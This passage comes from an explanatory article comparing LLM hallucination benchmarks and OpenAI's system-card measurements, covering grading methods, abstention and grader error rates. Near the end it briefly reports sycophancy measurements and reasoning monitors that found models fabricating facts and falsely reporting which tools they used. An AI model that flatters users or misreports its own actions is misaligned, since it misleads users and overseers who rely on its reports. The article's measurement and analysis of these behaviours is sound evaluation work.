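Some of the requests aren't factual questions. A joke about women may be offensive, but it doesn't present a false statement as fact. Requests for images are less clear, because a model hallucinates if it falsely says it has attached a picture, but not if it simply fails to produce one. Removing both types raises GPT-4-Turbo's average only slightly, to 19.7%. These requests make it harder to say what the benchmark measures, but they don't explain why the rate is so high.

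Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on hard questions "might not fully encapsulate the breadth of everyday user-LLM interactions." They also describe the benchmark as reflecting real-world interactions, which is true of the questions' wording, but the benchmark has a larger share of hard questions than everyday use does. *HalluLens* (2025) similarly warns that HaluEval 2.0, a different benchmark, may overstate how common hallucinations are in real use because it emphasizes edge cases.

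### The case for a hard set

Hard questions make it easier to tell models apart. Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo are almost level on two general chatbot benchmarks, with scores of 8.30 and 8.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 94.78% and 93.42% on AlpacaEval. On HaluEval-Wild they are 16 points apart. The general benchmarks don't specifically measure hallucination, so some of the difference in gaps may come from what each test measures rather than how hard it is.

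Hard questions can also reduce the number of answers needed to compare two models. If the models hallucinate on 2% and 3% of ordinary requests, a tester needs about 3,800 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If their rates on hard questions are 20% and 30%, about 290 answers from each are enough. This greatly reduces the work when people have to check the answers. The tester still has to assume that the model with fewer errors on hard questions also makes fewer on ordinary ones, which may be false.

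HaluEval-Wild would be a poor choice for comparing current models because some of its questions are hard only for a chatbot that can't search the web or handle images. For questions about current events, the judging instructions count an answer as hallucinated unless the model admits that it lacks access to the information, so a chatbot that looked up today's weather and reported it correctly could fail. Zhu and colleagues expected the reference answers to need updating, but the judging instructions would need changes too.

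Nobody appears to have published HaluEval-Wild scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Later researchers have mostly cited HaluEval-Wild to compare it with their own tests. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) criticises it for lacking reliable evidence documents and lists it as having 6,505 examples, which is the number of candidates in the first version rather than the number of test questions.

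Newer hard test sets can still reveal differences between recent models. *HalluHard* (2026) tests them over several turns on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Average hallucination rates range from 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate is 60.0%.

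## WildHallucinations: names extracted from a million conversations

Zhu and colleagues tested models on users' own questions and then struggled to grade the answers. To make grading easier, Zhao and colleagues took only names from WildChat for WildHallucinations. They then asked 15 models, in their own words, to write a paragraph about each name.

### From messages to names

Zhao and colleagues started with the English messages in WildChat that had no toxicity flag. GPT-3.5 extracted the proper nouns, such as people, places, companies and products. It sometimes included common nouns, so GPT-4o checked each extracted word or phrase. GPT-4o then removed names with more than one meaning. "Mercury", for example, could be a planet, a metal or a singer, so it would be unclear which one to grade a model's description against.

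Next, the researchers searched Google for each remaining name and collected the text of up to ten results. They discarded dead links, paywalled pages and sites that require a login, such as Facebook and LinkedIn, and dropped any name left with no usable pages. The names they kept had about six pages each. In a manual check of 100 names, all were unambiguous and had relevant pages, though some also had off-topic ones.

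The paper gives the final number of names as both 7,917 and 7,919. It reports 118,785 answers from 15 models, or 7,919 per model, but Zhao and colleagues list 7,917 names in the public dataset. The names range from Nigeria, Hurricane Katrina and the Boston Celtics to Jeyam Driving School and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. People, culture and computing are the largest of the 20 subject areas.

According to the paper, 52% of the names have no Wikipedia page. This means that none of the pages collected for those names came from Wikipedia, so some may have a Wikipedia article that didn't appear in Google's top ten results.

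The filters make grading easier, but they also remove cases that a hallucination test might need. Without ambiguous names, the test can't show whether a model confuses two people who share a name. Dropping names with no web pages removes many cases in which the model should abstain, such as a question about a product that doesn't exist. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. If it was more likely to approve names it recognized, the final list would slightly favor it.

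### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Every model received the same request: "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" Zhao and colleagues checked the answers with a procedure originally designed for biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had developed it because a long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer hides a lot. It has three steps:

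1. A language model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program finds the passages in a chosen source that are most relevant to each statement.
3. A language model reads those passages and decides whether they support the statement.

The score for an answer *y* is the share of its claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{supported claims in } y}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

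A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answered, excluding abstentions. Subtracting the score from 100% gives a kind of claim-level error rate that weights every answer equally, however many claims it contains.

The procedure assumes that the source either clearly supports a claim or clearly doesn't, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. But Wikipedia omits some true claims. When the researchers searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, they found support for three.

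Using web pages, as Zhao and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but web pages contradict each other more often. For example, one source listed a Microsoft researcher as an assistant managing director and another as a deputy managing director.

Zhao and colleagues reported two scores. WildFactScore is the FActScore with web pages as the source. The strict score gives an answer one point if the pages support every claim in it and zero otherwise. Abstentions also get zero.

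The first score is high partly because many claims are trivial. One model's paragraph about the University of Cambridge yielded 33 claims. Two were that it is a university, and three were that its colleges, buildings, or both attract visitors. A model can get dozens of such claims right and still be wrong about the fact a user needed.

### What the 15 models scored

The table shows how many requests each model answered and the average share of supported claims in its answers. It covers the five subjects with more than 500 names each. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now of historical interest.

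| Model | Answered | All names | People | Culture | Places | Computing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3% | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2% | 92.1% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
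| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.1% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.0% | 86.7% | 78.2% | 86.6% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.3% | 86.1% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Command R+ (web search) | 97.2% | 85.6% | 78.1% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 84.9% |
| Command R (web search) | 99.6% | 85.4% | 76.8% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 84.5% |
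| Sonar-Large (web search) | 97.7% | 85.2% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Sonar-Small (web search) | 97.9% | 83.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 83.1% | 71.6% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 78.6% | 67.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.1% | 75.1% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% |

WildHallucinations reports the same response rate (88.07%) and the same number of claims per answer (30.27) for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

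**Subject.** People were the hardest subject for 13 of the 15 models. The mix of subjects also affects which model ranks first. Claude 3 Haiku scored highest overall, but GPT-4o scored higher on culture, places and computing. GPT-4o would rank first in a test of just these five subjects if fewer than about 6% of the answers were about people and the rest were split equally among the other four.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how rare each name is from its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. "Nigeria" should have a low perplexity and "AHKCvJoyInterface", the name of a piece of software, a high one. This is only a rough guide, because an obscure person with a common first name and surname could also have a low-perplexity name. The researchers compared eight models on groups of names with different perplexities. Models without web search did much worse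 on rare names, especially Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Opus, while models with search were affected less. Min and colleagues had found a similar pattern in biographies, where the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure.

All eight models also did worse on names without a Wikipedia page, even the Command R models, which could search the web. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops.

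The comparisons by rarity and by Wikipedia coverage both use the strict score. A model that says "I don't know" more often about obscure names will get a lower strict score even if it hallucinates no more often. The grader may also have fewer useful pages for an obscure name and so mark more true claims as unsupported. Rare names probably cause more hallucinations, as Min and colleagues' results suggest, but the drop in the strict score isn't a good measure of the increase.

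Zhao and colleagues also turned off web search in the four models that had it. Strict scores fell for three of them and rose for Sonar-Large. They also examined 119 unsupported claims from Command R and Command R+. In 44% of cases, the model had found the right information but misreported it. Another 4% came from finding the wrong pages, 18% involved sources that contradicted each other, and 28% were grading mistakes. For example, the grader rejected a claim that a camera's screen has 4.2 million dots, although the page gave the number as 4,200,000. Search has since helped more on some tests, including HalluHard.

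### How abstention changed the ranking

Claude 3 Haiku ranked first, but its average excludes the 27% of requests it declined. If it mostly declined the names it would have described least accurately, its average covers an easier set of names than GPT-4o's. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared the five highest-scoring models on 5,891 names that all five answered.

| Model | Supported claims, all names answered | Supported claims, shared names | Fully supported answers, shared names |
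|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 95.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.4% | 93.7% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.1% | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.6% | 92.9% | 34.5% |

On the shared names, GPT-4o moves into first place and GPT-3.5 catches up with Haiku. Haiku's score hardly changes because it had declined to answer about most of the excluded names.

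Comparing the two sets of scores also shows how hard the excluded names were. GPT-3.5 averaged 88.8% on the roughly 7,670 requests it answered and 93.7% on the 5,891 shared names, so it must have averaged about 73% on the other 1,780. The same calculation gives about 83% for GPT-4o. At least one of the five models had declined each of these names, so the models that abstained mostly avoided names on which others made many more errors.

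The size of the shared set doesn't quite match the response rates. Haiku's rate of 72.59% implies about 5,750 answers, fewer than the 5,891 in the shared set. The rates are approximate in any case, because Zhao and colleagues identified abstentions by searching for particular phrases. One was "provide more", so their program would count a correct paragraph as an abstention if it said that a charity aims to provide more housing.

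Neither score handles abstention well. The first ignores it, so a model could reach 100% by answering only about Nigeria. The strict score gives zero for both abstentions and false answers, which creates an incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues criticize. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the main score. Readers can then at least see that Haiku ranked first while giving far fewer answers.

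### Why so many answers were fully correct

GPT-4o's results on the shared names also show how its errors were distributed. The pages supported 95.1% of its claims, and its answers contained about 27 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 95.1% chance of being supported, the share of fully supported answers would be

$$0.951^{27} \approx 0.26$$

or 26%. The actual share was 39.7%, so the errors cluster. GPT-4o gave more perfect answers than independent errors would produce, and its remaining answers contained more errors each. An average answer had about 1.3 unsupported claims. Since about 60% of answers had at least one, those answers had about 2.2 each.

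The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o was much more accurate about some names than others. Repeated claims would have a similar effect, since one mistake about a university's colleges can make three claims wrong. GPT-4o's 39.7% is the rate expected if each answer had about 18 independent claims instead of 27.

Differences in answer length also explain some of the gap. Suppose half the answers had 14 claims and the other half had 40. The average would still be 27, but if errors were independent, 31% of answers would be fully supported instead of 26%. The average of 27 also comes from all of GPT-4o's answers, and its answers about the shared names may have been longer or shorter.

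The strict score therefore depends on how much a model writes as well as how accurate it is. On the shared names, GPT-3.5 and Haiku both have 93.7% of their claims supported, but GPT-3.5 has more fully supported answers (39.0% compared with 33.2%). Its answers averaged 22 claims and Haiku's averaged 27, so Haiku had more chances to make a mistake in each answer.

### Correcting for claims wrongly marked as unsupported

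Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed every claim that the grader had marked as unsupported in three models' answers about 50 names. Between 19% and 27% of these claims were not mistakes by the model. Either the search step had missed the evidence, or the grader had misjudged it.

These figures allow a rough correction. GPT-4o's score of 92.33% leaves 7.67% of claims unsupported. According to the review, 19.44% of those were false alarms, so the corrected rate is

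$$7.67\% \times (1 - 0.1944) \approx 6.2\%$$

| Model | Unsupported claims | False alarms among them | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.6% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 19.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 13.0% | 26.7% | 9.5% |

The order of the three models stays the same, which supports Zhao and colleagues' view that grading errors affect them about equally. The false-alarm rates are imprecise, though, because they are based on only 50 names.

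A more serious weakness is that the correction ignores false claims the grader accepted, because the reviewers looked only at claims marked as unsupported. When ChatGPT acted as the grader in Min and colleagues' tests, most of its mistakes were of this kind. Even a low rate of such mistakes would matter here, because the grader accepted about twelve times as many of GPT-4o's claims as it rejected. If just 1.6% of the accepted claims were false, they would cancel out the whole correction and put GPT-4o's true error rate back at about 7.7%. If 3% were false, it would be about 9%. A better review would also sample from the accepted claims.

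### What the names represent

Zhao and colleagues tested names instead of users' questions because checking a description of a named thing is more objective than checking an answer to an open-ended question, and because researchers can collect the evidence in advance. They also argue that a model has to know about the things users mention before it can answer questions about them accurately.

The first reason is convincing, because the grader in WildHallucinations can compare each claim with passages from real web pages, while the one in HaluEval-Wild had to rely on reference answers that GPT-4 wrote.

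The second reason is weaker. Some requests that mention a name, such as one to correct the grammar in an email to Binance, require almost no knowledge of it. For other requests, general knowledge isn't enough. A model could write an accurate paragraph about Aspen Plus, a program for simulating chemical plants, and then invent a menu option when a user asks how to run a simulation. WildHallucinations wouldn't detect that error because its prompts don't include the user's question.

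A name can also appear in a conversation when the user doesn't want information about it. The list includes the Canon EOS R3, a camera that some users may have wanted to know about but others may have mentioned while asking for an image prompt in a certain photographic style. Users also paste in articles, stories and code, which can contain dozens of names they never ask about.

Questions without proper nouns, such as "Why does my knee hurt when I climb stairs?", contribute nothing to the benchmark. This excludes many questions about cooking, relationships and basic science.

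Each name also appears only once, no matter how many people mentioned it. Like removing duplicate messages, this gives rarely mentioned names more weight than they had in WildChat.

The public dataset doesn't include mention counts or the original questions, but WildChat is public, so a tester could search it for each name and count the conversations that mention it. These counts would correct the weights within WildChat, but not WildChat's bias towards people who already work with AI. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark inherits this bias and covers only English. A person's name can also be sensitive even without the surrounding messages.

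WildHallucinations is therefore a good test of how accurately models describe a wide range of things, including many that a benchmark based on Wikipedia would omit. It gives little evidence of how often WildChat's users received false information.

### Later uses

Researchers have since used the names for training as well as testing. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 80% of them for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They taught two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each sentence, and GPT-4o checked the sentences against the web pages in the dataset. Before training, the rank correlation between Llama-3-8B's confidence and its accuracy was only 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, it was between 0.57 and 0.63. *LoGU* (2024) had already trained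 models on WildHallucinations to express uncertainty in long answers. Models trained on these names may do better on them than on names they haven't seen, so the full list is less useful for testing those models.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used WildHallucinations only as a test. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it only when a grader found nothing in its answer that contradicted retrieved web pages. The share of wrong claims on WildHallucinations fell from 47.6% to 29.2%. The training prompts also came from WildChat, so some names may have appeared in both training and testing. Such overlap probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the rate on a separate set of biographies fell by a similar proportion, from 76.2% to 45.8%.

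On the biographies, the trained model improved mostly by writing less. Its answers went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen and colleagues used different models to extract and check claims from those used in 2024, so Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate of 47.6% before training isn't comparable with the 21.4% of claims marked as unsupported for the older Llama-3-8B.

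## OpenAI's GPT-5 tests: real traffic and curated benchmarks side by side

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's production traffic. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it tested its models on prompts it describes as representative of that traffic and on three public benchmarks. The new reasoning model's error rate was 13% to 85% lower than the old one's, depending on the test.

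GPT-5 is a system of several models. A router sends most questions to gpt-5-main, a fast model, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

### Results on ChatGPT prompts

The models could search the web in this test, as they can by default in ChatGPT. The first three columns come from OpenAI, and the last is calculated from them. For example, if 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, its 7.2 correct claims per answer were 95.5% of the total, and each answer had about 0.34 wrong claims on average.

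| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The number of correct claims matters because a model can lower its error rate by saying less, as Chen and colleagues' trained model did on biographies. Saying less explains little of the improvement here. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims per answer and 70% fewer wrong ones. The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main was smaller, with 13% fewer correct claims and 38% fewer wrong ones.

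The remaining errors also seem to have been milder. o3 had about 20 answers with a major error for every 100 wrong claims, while gpt-5-thinking had about 14. Either a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims were major, or its major errors were concentrated in fewer answers.

None of these rates measures what ChatGPT users experienced after the launch. OpenAI appears to have given every model the same mix of prompts, but the router sends each model a different mix. If it sent a random fifth of prompts to gpt-5-thinking and the rest to gpt-5-main, about 10% of answers would contain a major error. The router doesn't choose at random, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Users who reach their usage limits also get smaller models, which OpenAI didn't include in this test.

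It's also hard to know how representative the prompts were, because OpenAI doesn't give their number, dates or languages, or the rules for leaving some out. In the same card, it uses similar words for its "Production Benchmarks", safety tests with conversations "representative of production data" that it designed to be more challenging than its standard set. OpenAI doesn't say it made the hallucination test more challenging in this way, so the prompts probably do approximate ordinary traffic, but outsiders can't check the sampling.

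Even a perfect sample of old prompts might not predict live results. The card offers one check on this, for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The fixed test roughly predicted the size of the live improvement, which is mildly encouraging for the hallucination test too.

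### How far to trust the grader

People agreed with OpenAI's web-connected grader on 75% of the claims they checked, and OpenAI judged that the grader found more of the real errors. Disagreement on 25% of claims is surprisingly high when most claims are true. If the grader and the people each marked 10% of claims as wrong, they would disagree on at most 20%. To reach 25% while finding more errors than the people did, the grader must have marked at least an eighth of the claims as wrong. The checked claims were therefore probably more doubtful than typical ones, or the people could give a third answer, such as "unsure". In either case, agreement on ordinary claims could be well above 75%. The check also covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so it can't reveal errors in sentences that the grader skipped.

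False alarms by the grader would make the improvement look smaller than it was. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims and caught every false claim, the true rates would be about 10% for o3 and 1.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of about 85% instead of the measured 65%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real false-alarm rate, so the 65% is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

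### The benchmarks in the same card

A language model wrote the questions in LongFact, each of which asks for a detailed answer about either a specific object, such as a person or place, or a broad concept. OpenAI also used FActScore's requests for biographies of notable people. For both, o3 extracted the claims from the answers and checked them online, and OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors.

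SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, according to OpenAI. The models answered without web access, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions they got wrong.

The next table combines the ChatGPT and SimpleQA results with figures from two charts in OpenAI's card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Test | Browsing | What counts as an error | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
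|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts | On | Wrong claim | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| ChatGPT prompts | On | Answer with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| LongFact concepts | On | Wrong claim | 4.5% | 0.7% | 84% |
| LongFact objects | On | Wrong claim | 5.1% | 0.8% | 84% |
| Biographies | On | Wrong claim | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| LongFact concepts | Off | Wrong claim | 5.9% | 1.1% | 81% |
| LongFact objects | Off | Wrong claim | 7.9% | 1.4% | 82% |
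| Biographies | Off | Wrong claim | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |
| SimpleQA, all questions | Off | Wrong answer | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| SimpleQA, attempted questions | Off | Wrong answer | 46% | 42% | 8% |

The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was smaller on real prompts than on LongFact but larger than on SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking was barely better. Either curated benchmark alone would therefore give a misleading estimate of the improvement on real prompts.

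Part of the contrast comes from measuring the falls as proportions. In percentage points, they were fairly close, at 8.2 on ChatGPT prompts and 6 on SimpleQA. But o3 started from a much higher rate on SimpleQA, so the 6-point fall removed a much smaller share of the errors there.

### Separating the causes

The 65% and 13% reductions come from tests that differ in several ways, and no single comparison in the card separates the effects of all these differences.

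**Browsing** is the easiest explanation to examine, because OpenAI ran LongFact and the biographies with and without it, using the same grader and counting rule. Web access cut o3's error rate on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%, and it cut gpt-5-thinking's by a similar proportion. As a result, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 81% to 85% lower than o3's in every case. Browsing therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference between SimpleQA and the other tests. This isn't certain, because OpenAI didn't publish SimpleQA results with browsing, and a search engine may help more with a single date than with a long biography.

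In the ChatGPT test, the 65% and 78% reductions come from the same models, prompts and browsing setting, but they differ in both the unit counted and the severity of error. The 65% reduction is in claims with any error, and the 78% reduction is in answers with a major error. To separate the two effects, we would need the share of answers with any error, which the card doesn't include. For o3, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. For gpt-5-thinking, it could be from 4.8% to about 34%, the upper limit if every wrong claim were in a different answer.

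Severity doesn't explain why SimpleQA's reduction is much smaller than 65%, since both figures include errors of any severity. The unit of measurement doesn't explain much of the gap either. A SimpleQA answer normally makes one claim, so its error rate on attempted questions is close to a claim-level rate.

**Abstention** doesn't explain the contrast between SimpleQA and real traffic, because adjusting for it makes the contrast larger. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking was right on 55% of questions and wrong on 40%, so it abstained on about 5%. o3 was right on 54% and wrong on 46%, so it hardly ever abstained. About five points of the six-point drop in error rate therefore came from declining to answer, and only one from knowing more answers. The claim-level rate on ChatGPT prompts gives no direct credit for abstaining, because an answer of "I don't know" contains no claims. Scoring SimpleQA the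 same way, on attempted questions only, shrinks the relative reduction in its error rate from 13% to 8%.

Abstention matters far more for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Its error rate on SimpleQA was 26%, compared with 40% for the full model, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. When it did attempt an answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the full model. Kalai and colleagues use a question in Māori to explain how a weaker model can hallucinate less. A model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain, while one with a little has to determine whether that is enough to answer.

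**The prompts** and the kind of answer they call for are the most likely remaining explanation. Each SimpleQA question is about a particular fact, so a model has to supply it, guess or abstain. A model writing a biography can choose which claims to make. If it isn't sure when someone became a professor, it can leave out the year without saying so. gpt-5-thinking and o3 answered almost the same share of SimpleQA questions correctly, but gpt-5-thinking made 85% fewer errors per claim in biographies written without browsing. The simplest explanation is that it was much better than o3 at leaving out details it was unsure of.

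That explanation would be easier to test if OpenAI had published the number of claims per answer on LongFact and the biographies. A sharp fall in correct claims would suggest that gpt-5-thinking was avoiding errors by writing less. On ChatGPT prompts, where the counts are available, correct claims fell only slightly, but the models could look things up.

Like SimpleQA questions, requests for citations leave a model little room to omit what it doesn't know, because a citation needs an author, a title and a date. A news story reposted by Human Progress reports that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations in literature reviews, half the figure for GPT-4o. Many real prompts probably leave more room for omission than a request for a citation but less than an open-ended request for a biography, which would fit the intermediate reduction on ChatGPT traffic.

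### Real prompts produced more errors than LongFact

LongFact and the biographies gave much lower hallucination rates than ordinary use, though HaluEval-Wild might suggest that curated benchmarks always give higher ones. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 4.5% of claims in its answers to ChatGPT prompts, compared with at most 1.0% in its benchmark answers. For o3, the rates were 12.7% on ChatGPT prompts and between 4.5% and 5.7% on the benchmarks.

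This comparison keeps the model, the availability of browsing and the claim-level counting the same, but the grader may have differed. OpenAI names o3 as the grader for the benchmarks, but says only that a language model with web access graded the answers to ChatGPT prompts. The benchmark grader could also mark a claim "unsure", and the rate could depend on how those claims are counted.

A real difference in difficulty is still plausible. Notable people and broad concepts tend to have plenty of reliable web pages about them, but users ask about local businesses, new software versions or documents they have pasted in, for which the evidence may be thin or contradictory. This makes errors more likely, but it also makes correct claims harder to confirm, so some of the extra errors recorded may be false alarms. If the grader for ChatGPT prompts wrongly flagged about 3% of correct claims and the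 benchmark grader almost none, that alone could make an 84% improvement appear as the 65% that OpenAI measured.

The fast models are harder to compare because the charts give their benchmark rates only with browsing off. If the bars follow the order of the legend, GPT-4o got fewer claims wrong than gpt-5-main on biographies (5.6% vs. 6.9%) and LongFact objects (1.1% vs. 1.3%). But gpt-5-main had lower error rates on ChatGPT prompts with browsing on (9.6% vs. 12.9%) and on SimpleQA without browsing (47% vs. 52%). A company that used the biographies to choose between the two would pick the model that did worse on real traffic, though gpt-5-main may simply have been better at using search.

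The gap between GPT-4o and o3 changes even more. They had almost the same error rate on ChatGPT prompts, but without browsing, o3's error rate on biographies was more than four times GPT-4o's. Browsing probably explains much of this difference, since it brought o3's rate on biographies down to 5.7%. A test with browsing off may be a reasonable guide for developers who use these models through OpenAI's API, where many requests have no browsing tool, but it exaggerates o3's weakness for ChatGPT users.

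### The measure in later cards

OpenAI has not used the traffic test in every document since. In an October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI gave only SimpleQA results for hallucination. The updated GPT-5 model was wrong on 52% of questions, compared with 49% for the August version.

OpenAI repeated the traffic test with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and reported both wrong claims and answers with a major error. It concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

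The figures below come from press reports. Lyubimova, writing about the card's charts, lists the rates in the first two columns. The last column comes from a Mashable story reposted in techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025).

| Model | Wrong claims, browsing on | Answers with a major error, browsing on | Answers with a major error, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
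| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

The average hallucination rates in the Mashable story, such as 10.9% for GPT-5.2, are almost certainly shares of answers that contained errors, rather than of individual claims that were wrong. The story's 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with browsing matches the share of answers with a major error in Lyubimova's account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) also supports this reading. It reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers had no errors with search and 87.3% had none without it, leaving 8.8% and 12.7% with errors.

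For GPT-5.2, the announcement gives 93.9% and 88.0%, or error rates of 6.1% and 12.0%. These error rates are slightly higher than the press figures, perhaps because the test settings differed. OpenAI ran the models at maximum reasoning effort for the announcement, which most ChatGPT users wouldn't choose, so even these rates don't describe typical use.

These results show the effect of browsing on real prompts, which the August card couldn't. Browsing cut the share of GPT-5.2's answers with errors by about half in both sets of figures. GPT-5.1 had a lower share than GPT-5 without browsing (12.7% compared with 16.8%) but a higher share with it (8.8% compared with 7.3%). OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.2 had 30% fewer answers with errors than GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the better of the two older models with browsing, the reduction in the press figures was about 21%.

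The December rates can't be treated as a continuation of the August rates. With browsing on, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, but its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The first rate can't have fallen by about three quarters while the second rose by about half without some change in the test. The grader may have split answers into many more claims in December, which would lower the claim-level rate even if the answers were the same. The prompts, the severity rules or the model version may also have changed. Comparing models within one card avoids most of these problems.

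OpenAI also used a classifier to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% in each. This rate is presumably the share of individual claims that were wrong, since 5.8% of its answers overall had a major error. The chance that an answer to a tax question contains a major error could therefore be well above 1%.

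The same card reports that OpenAI ran automated monitors over the model's reasoning on live traffic in trials before release and found deception in 1.6% of cases. OpenAI's definition of deception covers fabricated facts and citations, false reports about which tools the model used, and answers that sound more confident than the model's reasoning. That definition excludes honest mistakes, so the 1.6% isn't a hallucination rate. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. GPT-5.2 invented answers more often than earlier models, partly because some prompts told it to output only an integer, which left no room to say that the image was missing.

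By September 2026, OpenAI had changed the measure again. In the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, it reports results only on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and warns against reading them as production rates. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 4.2% for Astra, but doesn't name the test. Without knowing the prompts or the unit of counting, readers can't tell whether Astra's 4.2% measures the same thing as the 4.5% of claims that gpt-5-thinking got wrong in August 2025.

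## Testing on conversations that users flagged as wrong

In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, OpenAI measured hallucinations on prompts that it described as representative of ChatGPT traffic. From March 2026, it also reported hallucinations on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Because these conversations were selected for earlier failures, testing on them can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use.

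### The results from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6

The series starts with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a fast model for everyday chats. OpenAI tested the model on flagged conversations and on a separate set of questions about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It used flagged prompts again for GPT-5.4 the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed in April and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May. The GPT-5.5 Instant percentages below are OpenAI's, as quoted in FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the August versions of two models, Sol and the smaller Luna.

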